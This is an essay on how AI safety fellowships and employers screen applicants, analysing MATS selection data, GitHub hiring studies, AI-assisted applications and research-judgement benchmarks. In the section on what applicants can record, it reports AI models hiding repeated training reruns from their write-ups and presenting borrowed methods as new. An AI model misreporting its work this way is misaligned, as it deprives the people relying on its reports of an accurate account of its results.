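|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In cohort 9, an admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a rejected one 78% of the time.

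The correlations with mentors' ratings are close to zero, so mentors rated fellows with excellent scores no higher than fellows with weaker ones. Each estimate is imprecise on its own, but pooling the three cohorts gives an average correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.05.

The admission figures also make the test look more predictive than it is. MATS used the scores in selection, so reviewers may have admitted people because they scored high. The analysis also counts anyone caught cheating as having scored zero, which raises the AUC because MATS presumably rejected nearly all of them.

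MATS used a different coding test for summer 2026. Among 676 applicants, the test predicted who got onto a stream's list with an AUC of 0.61, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*. Adding the test to the composite score raised the AUC from 0.677 to 0.688, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Other signals that predicted selection

The composite did somewhat better than the coding test. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached mentors, its AUC for being ranked was 0.68.

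The research-taste test had an AUC of 0.63. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* also gives the results by grade:

| Grade on the research-taste test | Applicants | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

(The AUC also includes the 24 people flagged for misusing AI tools. Their high scores rarely got them ranked, so the figure for honest test-takers is probably a little higher.)

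Taste scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so the test seems to measure something the composite doesn't. Using both raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. The people who took the test were also stronger to begin with, averaging 2.68 on the composite, compared with 2.25 for those who reached mentors without taking it.

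Streams were most likely to rank applicants who did well on several measures. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five signals each applicant was above the median on: the composite, the coding test, the taste test, agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks, and the number of AI safety activities. Streams ranked 9% of the applicants who were above the median on none or one, and 16 of the 24 who were above it on all five. But only applicants who took the taste test could reach five, and streams ranked test-takers more often anyway.

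All these figures measure mentors' choices. The taste test could be excellent at finding people who will do good research, or only at finding people who impress mentors, and MATS has published nothing that would show which. The analysis came out in May 2026, before mentors had rated the summer fellows, so it could not include a comparison of the composite with those ratings either.

### What predicted good work in the fellowship

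MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines all the available application data from cohorts 7 to 9. For cohort 7, this was the coding score, education level, and counts of the skills that a language model had labelled "Familiar", "Applied" or "Expert". For cohorts 8 and 9, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together, these features explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. The text of the analysis gives the figure as less than 25%, but the results for cohorts 8 and 9 are higher.

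Even these figures are too high, because the analysis tested each model on the same people it was fitted to. A model with enough features will always fit accidental patterns in a small group, so even random numbers would explain some of the variation. The table estimates how much, assuming five features for cohort 7 and nine for the others, as the description of the method implies.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from random numbers | Explained after the standard adjustment |
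|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

For cohort 7, the application features did no better than random numbers would have. In the other two cohorts, when reviewers' scores were available, the features seem to have contained some information but left most of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation must come from things no application contains, such as how well a fellow gets on with the mentor and whether the project works. The sample sizes are also slightly uncertain, since MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts.

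A separate comparison suggests that most of the predictive power came from the reviewers' scores. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the four reviewer scores explained 16% of the variation in ratings among 86 fellows from cohort 8 and 18% among 59 from cohort 9. The counts of "Familiar", "Applied" and "Expert" skills explained 5% and 6%, barely more than random numbers would.

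An extra "Applied" skill on a CV appears to give MATS very little information about how someone will perform. A reviewer's judgement of the person's research independence may be more informative, and a good independent project could reasonably influence that judgement. But the analysis doesn't include what reviewers based their scores on. The comparison is also unfair to the newer system, because nobody had calculated its full ratings for the older cohorts.

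References from AI safety organisations seemed to predict selection better than performance. In MATS's summer 2026 data, streams were much more likely to rank applicants who had one, though among people who had already reached mentors the AUC was only 0.57. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines later performance for 86 fellows in cohort 9. The 32 with such a reference had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. With groups this small, chance could easily produce that gap. The reference also did not improve a prediction that already used the reviewers' scores.

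The same table shows a larger gap, in an unexpected direction. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, half a point below everyone else. This is weak evidence that such references are a bad sign, because the analysis compared seven kinds of referee and one was likely to look odd by chance.

### Earlier publications

Publication record is the signal in the MATS data that most resembles a portfolio, although most papers have supervisors and co-authors. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses application features to predict which fellows published after the programme. The AUCs range from 0.72 to 0.78 across four cohorts, and prior publication record was the strongest feature in cohorts 8 and 9.

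The samples make these AUCs less impressive. The cohort 8 model uses 21 people, ten of whom had published. Cohort 9 has 87 people, but only 13 had published because the cohort had finished just six months or so earlier. The AUCs are also in-sample, and the analysis replaced missing information with averages. The models would almost certainly perform worse on new applicants.

It is also unsurprising that people who have published go on to publish, since they know how to write a paper and may have collaborators or a half-finished draft. A publication record is therefore useful to a programme that wants papers, but it doesn't show that published applicants do better research than others given the same opportunities. According to the cross-cohort summary, publication record also predicted mentors' ratings, but in the detailed analysis of those ratings, no feature strongly predicted them in all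 three cohorts.

### The outside work test

The best check on MATS's composite was a five-hour research-engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI had designed independently. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between composite and task scores among the 87 people who finished the task, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.26.

The coding test and the software engineering rating each had a correlation of about 0.15 with the task. Both correlations are in the expected direction, but their intervals also include zero. Mathematics had a correlation of −0.17.

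This result is disappointing for the composite, but it does not show that the composite was useless. The task measured engineering under time pressure, while half the composite's weight was on research skills. The 87 people had also already passed several screens, including the composite itself.

### Why a useful test can show no correlation

Range restriction, the weakening of a correlation among people who have already passed a selection, affects nearly all these results. A small example shows how strong it can be. Ten people apply for a job and take a test. Suppose we could somehow employ all ten and see how they performed, with 10 as the best rank on both measures:

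| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Performance rank | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The correlation across all ten is 0.76, so the test is excellent. Now suppose the employer hires only G, H, I and J, who have the four best scores. Among those four, the correlation is exactly zero. An employer who looked only at the people it hired would conclude that the test was worthless, even though it had kept out the five weakest performers. (It also kept out F, the best of all, and the employer would never find out.)

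MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the composite an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 for those who reached mentors. Range restriction explains only part of this drop. The 0.82 is too high, because most applicants with low composites never reached a mentor and so could hardly be ranked.

Range restriction could explain the coding test's failure. In cohort 8, MATS admitted about 8% of the applicants with scores. If the test's correlation with performance among all applicants was really 0.33, the recent estimate for work samples, then admitting the top 8% on the test alone would have shrunk the correlation among the fellows to about 0.14. With 70 fellows, chance could then produce an observed correlation anywhere between about −0.10 and +0.36, so we could learn very little from a single cohort.

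The pooled result is harder to explain by range restriction, because the upper end of its interval is only about +0.05. MATS also considered much more than coding scores, so its fellows' scores probably varied more than in this calculation, and the correlation should have shrunk less. Range restriction alone is therefore not a good explanation for the test's low correlation.

Selection could also lower the correlation further in another way. Applicants with poor coding scores had to be unusually good at something else to get in, while those with excellent scores did not. The weak coders who were admitted would therefore tend to have other strengths that raised their ratings.

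The separate ratings fit this explanation fairly well. Coding scores correlated at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 with mentors' ratings of commitment, but only between −0.12 and +0.08 with ratings of research skill and execution. But stronger coders may really have been less committed to AI safety.

The coding test did not help to rank the people MATS admitted, but it might still have helped to reject people who could not program. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. A low pass mark would be a sensible compromise, since there is evidence against treating a very high score as better than a good one, but little evidence about people who failed.

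### How good are mentors' ratings?

A signal cannot predict ratings well if the ratings are mostly noise. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. If the ratings were unrelated, the figure would be close to 25%. The paper attributes the overlap to the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences every specific judgement about them. A mentor who likes a fellow may rate their knowledge of AI safety highly without having thought much about what they know. But good researchers may also be good in all four areas, and we can't tell the two explanations apart with these data.

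The ratings also vary little, which leaves little for screening signals to predict. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from 6 to 9, and half of all fellows fell within a range of less than two points. Different mentors rate different fellows, so some of the variation within that range must come from some mentors being stricter than others. Mentors also chose the fellows they rated, so they may be reluctant to admit that they chose badly.

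Mentors' ratings correlate only weakly with another measure of success, the scores reviewers give to the research plans fellows write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, with 72 to 98 fellows in each. The plan scores also had almost no relationship with later publications. Someone designing a better screen for MATS would first have to decide which kind of success it should predict.

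### The Nanda trainees

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* provides the closest thing to a test of projects against CVs. It identifies 23 summer 2026 applicants who had been through Neel Nanda's separate application process. Nanda had admitted them to his training phase based mainly on a short research project, while the central screen scored them mainly on their records. For comparison, the last row of the table shows other applicants who reached mentors only because a language model had recommended them for a particular stream.

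| Group | People | Average composite | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda trainees who passed the central screen | 9 | 2.87 | 5 (56%) |
| Nanda trainees who failed it | 14 | 2.12 | 8 (57%) |
| Other applicants let through on a recommendation | 118 | 2.25 | 13 (11%) |

The central screen would have rejected 14 of the 23, but streams ranked those 14 about as often as the nine it would have passed. Those 14 also did far better than the comparison group, even though that group had slightly higher composites. The projects may have revealed talent that was not evident from their CVs.

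But Nanda's own process had already chosen these people, and he may also have ranked them. The analysis does not record which streams did. If he did, the eight successes show only that he still liked some of the people he had liked earlier. Streams ranked 13 of the 23, and Nanda usually takes about eight fellows, so either his list was longer than usual or other mentors, perhaps including his colleague Arthur Conmy, ranked some of them.

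The trainees had also received weeks of training by then, so any later assessment would reflect more than their original projects. The groups are so small that the 95% interval for the eight out of 14 runs from 33% to 79%.

The comparison shows that two reasonable selection methods can disagree about most of the same people. Being ranked is itself a form of selection, so even a perfect record here would not show that the 14 did good research. The comparison would be much more informative if mentors who didn't know about Nanda's process rated the work of both groups at the end of the fellowship.

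### Public code and software hiring

Researchers have studied public code in software hiring for more than a decade, mostly using GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share their work. Much of this research is about whether employers notice public code, and less of it is about whether that code predicts good work on the job.

Programmers behave as if employers notice their open-source work. *Career Concerns As Public Good* (2024) followed about 22,900 developers on GitHub and compared those who moved to a new place for a job with those who moved for other reasons. Open-source activity was about 16% higher among the job movers while they were looking for work. So some of the work on a developer's profile is there to impress employers.

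Many people also believe that open-source work helped them get hired. In a 2017 GitHub survey, 30% of the roughly 2,000 people who answered the question said it had been very important in getting their current job, and another 22% said somewhat important (*Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey*). This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of why they were hired, and because the question was about a job they had already got, so the results would miss someone who contributed for years and never got an interview.

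The best evidence on employers' behaviour comes from a change GitHub made in May 2016. Until then, profiles showed only public contributions. The change let users also display how much they had contributed to private projects, which usually belonged to their employers. In *Big Data and Bigger Firms*, Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi (2024) linked the profiles of about 300,000 people in the United States to their work histories on LinkedIn. They estimated each person's productivity from private contributions made before the change, then looked at who changed jobs after it.

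After the change, people one standard deviation more productive became 5.7% more likely, relative to the average rate, to move to a firm with over 1,000 employees. There was no such trend in the two years before. There was also no effect when the researchers measured productivity by public contributions, which employers could already see. The productive people who moved included those with less experience, less schooling or degrees from less prestigious universities. Large firms whose recruiters used GitHub attracted more of them.

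This is good evidence that visible output can affect careers and partly make up for a thin CV. But a 5.7% increase is modest, about 106 moves instead of 100, and the people studied already had jobs. The private contributions were mostly assigned work, and recruiters could see how many there were but couldn't read the code. The study is therefore better evidence of how employers respond to a count of activity than of how they respond to a good independent project.

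Employers may often rely on such counts even when they could examine the work itself. Marlow and Dabbish (2013), in *Activity traces and signals in software developer recruitment and hiring*, found that most employers looked only at the total amount of activity on a profile, even though they considered the type of contribution and the way a person dealt with others important. An applicant who spends a month on one careful fix may therefore look less active than someone who corrects a spelling mistake every day.

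Hiring managers give more demanding answers when researchers ask them what they want. Saha, D'Andria and Menezes (2025), in *The Open Source Resume*, interviewed 20 people who hire entry-level software engineers in the United States. The researchers asked what on a CV would make a manager regret not interviewing the applicant, and how a student could show it through open-source work. Seventeen wanted evidence of problem solving, 14 of initiative and 13 of teamwork.

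The managers typically asked for six to ten solved issues of varying difficulty, at least one improvement that nobody had requested, and some helpful comments on other people's code. This is considerably more than the few beginner-level fixes that BlueDot suggests, and more than the researchers had seen students do in class.

Each manager signed an agreement to interview some students, usually five, who met the requirements. That makes these statements more credible than answers to an ordinary survey, where managers can say they value initiative without having to act on it. But the researchers recruited managers partly through their own networks, and they run a programme that helps students contribute to open source. They also do not know whether the interviews took place or led to jobs.

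### Does a good record of public code last?

An employer would also like to know whether someone whose past projects succeeded will succeed again. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, examined this for people who publish software packages on GitHub. They measured the impact of each person's contribution to a project by how many other packages came to depend on that project, adjusting for its age and programming community. Their main analysis covers about 14,000 careers, and they used a second group of similar size to check the results.

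Some people consistently had more impact than others. In the main analysis, a stable personal factor accounted for about a fifth of the tendency for one success to follow another, and the rest looked like momentum that faded over time. That split is uncertain, because other ways of handling a gap in the data put the personal share anywhere from 18% to 100%. The personal factor includes fame and connections as well as skill, since a well-known programmer's next package will attract users more easily than a stranger's.

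Ibrahim and Zaki's finding about short records is more useful for judging newcomers. They split each person's projects into two random halves and compared the average impact of the halves. The correlation was 0.29 among people with at least three projects and 0.53 among those with at least ten. A person's biggest success was almost equally likely to come at any point in their career, though slightly more likely near the beginning.

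They advise employers to look for consistency across many works instead of one hit. This is good advice, but it is hard to apply to someone with one or two projects. For such applicants, the number of people who use a project is a weak predictor of how the next one will do. Many good packages never gain any dependents, and a careful replication of a safety experiment might have three readers. To learn something from a project like that, a reviewer has to read the code and the write-up.

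## What does a project prove when AI can do much of the work?

Even a reviewer who reads the code and the write-up now learns less about the applicant than a few years ago, because an AI agent may have produced both. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less reliable at research tasks but improving fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

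Working code and tidy prose don't distinguish applicants as well as they used to. An applicant who wants to repeat the owl experiment can ask an agent to write the scripts, run them and draft the report. The result may look much like the work of someone who understood every step.

### The Bayes example with AI tools

In the earlier example, 40% of suitable applicants and 10% of the others had a strong project, and seeing one raised the chance that an applicant was suitable from 6% to about 20%. Suppose AI tools raise those shares to 60% and 40%. These rates are made up too, but they show how quickly the evidence weakens:

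| | Strong-looking project | No such project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Not suitable | 376 | 564 | 940 |
| Total | 412 | 588 | 1,000 |

The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, so a strong-looking project now raises the chance that an applicant is suitable only to about 9% (36 of 412). An employer who interviewed everyone with such a project would hold 412 interviews instead of 118 and meet only 12 more suitable people.

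Applicants without a project still have about a 4% chance of being suitable (24 of 588). At these rates, a project is much weaker evidence of suitability than it used to be, but not having one counts against an applicant as much as before.

AI tools don't necessarily weaken the signal, though. In Spence's model, a signal works when it takes less able people more effort to produce. If agents cut everyone's effort to a tenth, a project has to be ten times as ambitious to separate the two groups. If agents make the work equally easy for both groups, no project separates them. And if able people gain the most, because they give better instructions and notice more mistakes, projects could become more informative. The economist Bo Cowgill says something similar about written applications in the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, where he argues that generative AI can make differences between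 applicants harder or easier to see, depending on the conditions.

### What happened to cover letters

The best evidence on what happens when AI makes a signal easy to produce comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small one-off jobs and workers apply with a short written proposal and an asking price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the site's coding jobs, using a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

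Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the people they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the job site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

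Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulation results, not observed changes, and the model was fitted to data from before language models. Employers on the site also had little other information about ability, since visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation explained only about 3% of its estimated variation. An AI safety employer with references, tests and interviews would probably be less affected.

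It is less clear whether AI help gets an applicant further. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that access to Freelancer.com's writing tool raised workers' chances of a callback and improved weaker writers' letters the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest improvements among weaker applicants, but no increase in interview invitations, because the models had mostly improved standardised passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

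When AI can do much of the work, a project is still better evidence than a cover letter. Research engineers write code with AI agents, so a project made with one can still be a sample of the job. Writing cover letters isn't part of the job, so a letter shows little about an applicant once it takes no effort to write. It is hard, though, to work out what the person contributed to a project made with AI.

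### A hiring test that Anthropic's models could pass

Anthropic faced this difficulty with a take-home test for performance engineers, who make its models run faster on specialised chips. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes designing the test and then having to replace it. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. More than 1,000 people completed it. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic felt confident hiring them because of their test results.

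By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving Claude the whole task. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume started a second version from the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score after two. The person who set that score had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

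Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI, but he didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. But people usually spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume feared the best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

He then built a new test from a difficult problem he had once solved at work, and Claude solved that too. The version he settled on uses puzzles that allow only a tiny set of instructions and are unlike almost anything in normal programming. It provides no tools for finding errors, so candidates have to decide whether to build some, which they can ask a model to do. Early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work.

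This is a problem for the sampling argument, which favours tests that resemble the job. Realistic tasks are also the most common in models' training data, so Hume gave up some realism to keep the test useful. Anthropic has released much stronger models since he wrote in January 2026, so the puzzles may no longer be a useful test either.

Hume's account is more encouraging about longer work. With unlimited time, the best human solution to the original problem was still well ahead of anything Claude had achieved. Hume says his team's engineers now spend their time on hard debugging, designing systems and checking that they are correct, and simplifying code that Claude wrote. He finds these skills difficult to test objectively without a lot of time, but an applicant can show some of them in a project that lasts several weeks.

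### What the rules on AI use try to measure

MATS bans the use of language models in applications to try to see the applicant's own reasoning and writing. This is especially important when a language model also does the first reading, as in summer 2026, because without the ban it would mostly be rating text written by another model. The MATS analysis found signs that reviewers were already marking down AI-written text that year, and recommended a more explicit policy to deter AI writing and make selection fairer.

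Nanda takes nearly the opposite view. In his 2025 call for applications, he strongly recommended using language models for coding, writing or anything else, and provided a folder of reference files to load into them. He wants to know how well applicants will do research with the tools they would really use, so his task measures the person and the tools together. But applicants are responsible for the quality of everything they submit, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine text.

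Anthropic's rules on AI use depend on the hiring stage. It used to ask candidates not to use AI to answer key questions because it wanted to assess their genuine interest and motivation, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025). Two months later, it published *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), which asks candidates to write their own first drafts and then lets them use Claude to refine the wording. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but they may not use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise, as it did for Hume's test. The application is meant to show a person's real experience as clearly as possible, while the tests and interviews measure what they can do unaided.

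Reusing one write-up for every application can break these rules. Anthropic and Nanda would allow a project summary that the applicant drafted and Claude polished, but pasting it into a MATS form would break MATS's rule. That rule is about writing the application and does not mention code that someone built beforehand with an agent. Applicants are safest describing the project afresh on each form, in their own words, and being open about how they produced the code.

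### High scores from flagged applicants

The research-taste test at MATS shows why employers can't rely on the finished answer. According to MATS, the 24 people whom graders flagged for misusing AI tools scored 64.24 on average, almost the same as the 55 people in the highest tier, who averaged 64.38. Yet streams ranked only three of the 24, compared with nearly half of the highest tier. The flagged people were no more likely to be ranked than people in the lowest tier, who averaged 34.62.

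The graders' flag separated the 24 from the 55, since their scores were almost the same. Without it, the 24 could have made up about 30% of the people at the top of the list. The analysis doesn't explain how graders detected misuse or how often they were wrong, and people who used AI more carefully may be among the 55. The result is also a first warning about research judgement, since the test was supposed to measure it and people apparently got excellent marks with help from a model.

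### How employers check who did the thinking

Employers can ask applicants to explain their work. Some recruiters now ask for a recorded walkthrough of a test task or a written reflection on what the applicant would do differently. Others hold a live discussion or set tasks that involve interviewing someone. Accounts of these methods are mostly anecdotal. An applicant can also read a recorded walkthrough from an AI-written script.

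Live questions are harder to prepare for. In the earlier example about hints, an interviewer could ask why the applicant hinted only at wrong answers, or what she would have concluded if merely naming an option had changed 50 answers instead of nine. An applicant who designed the experiment should find both questions easy, while one who only read an agent's summary might manage the first but would probably struggle with the second.

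In the revised Bayes example, suppose that among applicants with a strong-looking project, 80% of the suitable ones and 20% of the unsuitable ones can answer such questions well. A good conversation then raises the chance that an applicant is suitable from 9% to about 28%, which is more than a strong project achieved by itself before AI tools. But talking to all 412 people for 20 minutes each would take 137 hours, so employers will tend to save these conversations for a shortlist, and applicants still have to get onto it with a CV and a form. Live discussion also gives more room for bias, such as towards confident speakers.

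An AI agent works much faster than a person, so a short deadline without supervision may favour applicants who delegate everything. Astra's five-hour task partly avoids this problem because applicants also have to present what they did. Anthropic relies heavily on live stages. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* reports that candidates go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, including one about their values and ethical dilemmas.

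### Is research judgement the skill left to show?

The evidence supports only part of the theory that AI can do the engineering but can't tell which questions and experiments are worthwhile. Many people now rely on this theory when they advise applicants to show judgement.

The strongest evidence against it comes from experimental design. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate coding agent ran every experiment, so the results depended on choosing what to try next, not on programming skill. The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's runs also cost about a thirtieth as much.

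But Sherburn's test supplies the problem and a score to improve, and models do worse when they have to come up with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slow its method was, and Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance. Newer models that probably already knew the paper still fell short. So execution remained a problem too, which doesn't fit the idea that only judgement is left for people.

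Models also struggle to choose between ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments. The larger models made many useful suggestions, but there was no evidence that the ones they picked as best were better than the ones they wrote first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that people later published. The models often found the same broad directions but rarely the same concrete approaches. Matching human papers is a questionable standard, since a good idea might be one that everyone missed. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that matched no human paper.

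The evidence closest to AI safety hiring comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even the best result could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

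The human figure is somewhat inflated because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score, from researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt strongly about their choice. Before discussion, agreement was 53%. An applicant with excellent judgement may therefore still meet a reviewer who thinks the project was a poor choice.

These results suggest that applicants should not rely on showing that they can raise a score on a fixed problem. Anthropic makes a related distinction within alignment research. Many known failures, such as deception, have public benchmarks that an automated researcher can use as targets, while other problems are hard to supervise because no such measure exists. An applicant who uses an agent to raise a model's honesty score by five points has shown less than one who finds that the test counts polite evasions as honest answers. Models may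 also learn to find such flaws, however. Sherburn estimates that the best models' advantage on his test has been doubling about every three months.

### What an applicant can record

Owen and Bye's account is also a useful guide to what to disclose, because both models left out of their write-ups what a reviewer most needed to know. The models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. Both also presented methods as new when their reasoning showed that they had borrowed from earlier work.

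Hidden reruns can make a new method look better than it is. If the new method is only as good as the old one, the best of ten runs of the new method will still beat a single run of the old one about 91% of the time. Applicants should report how many runs they did, including the failures, and how they chose the result they present. They should also name the work they built on, especially if an AI agent suggested the idea, because its output may not have included the source.

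A short log of decisions makes the applicant's own part easier to see. It could record why they chose the question, what they expected before each main experiment, which of the agent's suggestions they rejected, and what they checked by hand. Mistakes they caught in the agent's work are especially good evidence, because catching one usually takes an understanding of what the code was supposed to do. For the project about hints, a note at the end of the write-up might read:

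> A coding agent wrote the test program and the first labelling script. I chose the question, the comparison with a neutral sentence and the test that deletes the hint from the reasoning. I discarded the first run because three of the 20 outputs I read had been cut off. The script found 17 mentions of the hint, and I found five more by reading all 62 cases. The agent suggested dropping the second run without a hint to save time, but I kept it because some answers might have changed even without a hint.

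A model could invent a project log in a few seconds. Saving the log in the project's public history during the work makes it somewhat harder to fake, and publishing the plan before the first run helps more, but neither proves who did the thinking. The log is most useful in an interview, where someone can ask, for example, what would have happened without the second run.

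## Who can afford a project, and when is it better to apply first?

The study of hints described earlier would take at least 12 hours of someone's free time, and they would still have to apply for something afterwards. Applications are expensive too. The applicant to seven programmes mentioned at the start kept a log:

| Programme | Hours spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Rejected |
| Astra | 15.5 | Offer |
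| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MARS, a mostly online mentoring programme | 4 | Rejected |
| LASR Labs, in London | 4 | Withdrew |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 3 | No answer yet |
| Total | 61 | |

The time an application took had little to do with how selective the programme was. ERA was probably the most selective of the seven programmes, but its application took less than a sixth as long as the one for MATS.

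Someone with five free hours a week would need 12 weeks for these applications, or 20 weeks with a 40-hour project as well. But applicants often can't spread the work out like this. The applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* spent 35 to 40 hours applying to MATS. The first form took only two hours, but the answers for individual streams took 20 to 25 and were due within about a week, along with the tests. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow argues that unclear timelines select for people with plenty of free time. The fellow asks programmes to give applicants two weekends before a deadline, so that people with full-time jobs can apply to more than one programme.

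Computing usually costs less than the applicant's time is worth. BlueDot expects most participants in its project course to need $50 to $100 for initial experiments and up to $500 if those go well. Small experiments can run on a free graphics processor through Google Colab. If an applicant values an hour at £20, a 40-hour project takes £800 worth of time.

Those who succeed may have to move quickly. The South African fellow resigned and had six weeks to move out of a flat and leave the country. MATS covers a US visa if needed, but its funding lasts only 12 weeks. Giving up a permanent job for that is a bigger risk for a parent with a mortgage than for a recent graduate.

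### Who drops out

No study seems to have counted the people who would have done a good AI safety project but didn't have time. Research on related problems gives some idea of who they might be. *Towards Understanding Barriers and Mitigation Strategies of Software Engineers* (2022) found that jobs and family duties limited the time career changers had to learn programming and apply for work. Some took an intermediate job with a few software tasks to pay for the switch, then had even less time and felt stuck.

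Lunn, Ross and colleagues surveyed computing students at three Florida universities for *Uneven Playing Field*. The time students spent preparing for technical interviews was strongly related to how many job offers they received. It was also weakly related to their hours in jobs outside computing, but the test used doesn't show whether students who worked more hours prepared more or less. Caring duties had no significant relationship with preparation time, but only about 6% of the students cared for a child. Women were more likely to care for a child, yet they prepared for longer and received more offers than the other students.

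The best evidence that application costs keep good people out comes from a very different job market. In *The Selection of Talent*, Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021) ran an experiment with an employer in Addis Ababa that was hiring clerical workers. According to J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*, they randomly divided 4,689 people who phoned about the job, offering some about $4.50 to complete the employer's tests and a comparison group no such payment. The payment raised the share who applied from 41% to about 53%. It also doubled the number of applicants with very high cognitive ability scores, according to Caria's account for the World Bank. The improvement came mainly from women, unemployed people and those with little experience.

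A demanding hiring process can deter strong applicants as well as the unserious ones that employers sometimes say it screens out. In Addis Ababa, it removed some of the best applicants, and recruiters underestimated how much a small payment to applicants would help. A month of unpaid evenings on a project is a different obstacle from the bus fare those applicants faced, but it is larger.

Hardy, Gibson and colleagues found that among 327,517 job seekers in eight settings, those doing worse on an online assessment were more likely to quit it. This is compatible with the Ethiopian result, though it looks like the opposite, because Hardy and colleagues studied people who had already started an assessment, while the Ethiopian payment changed who applied at all. An employer's data won't include someone who never starts a project because of a second job.

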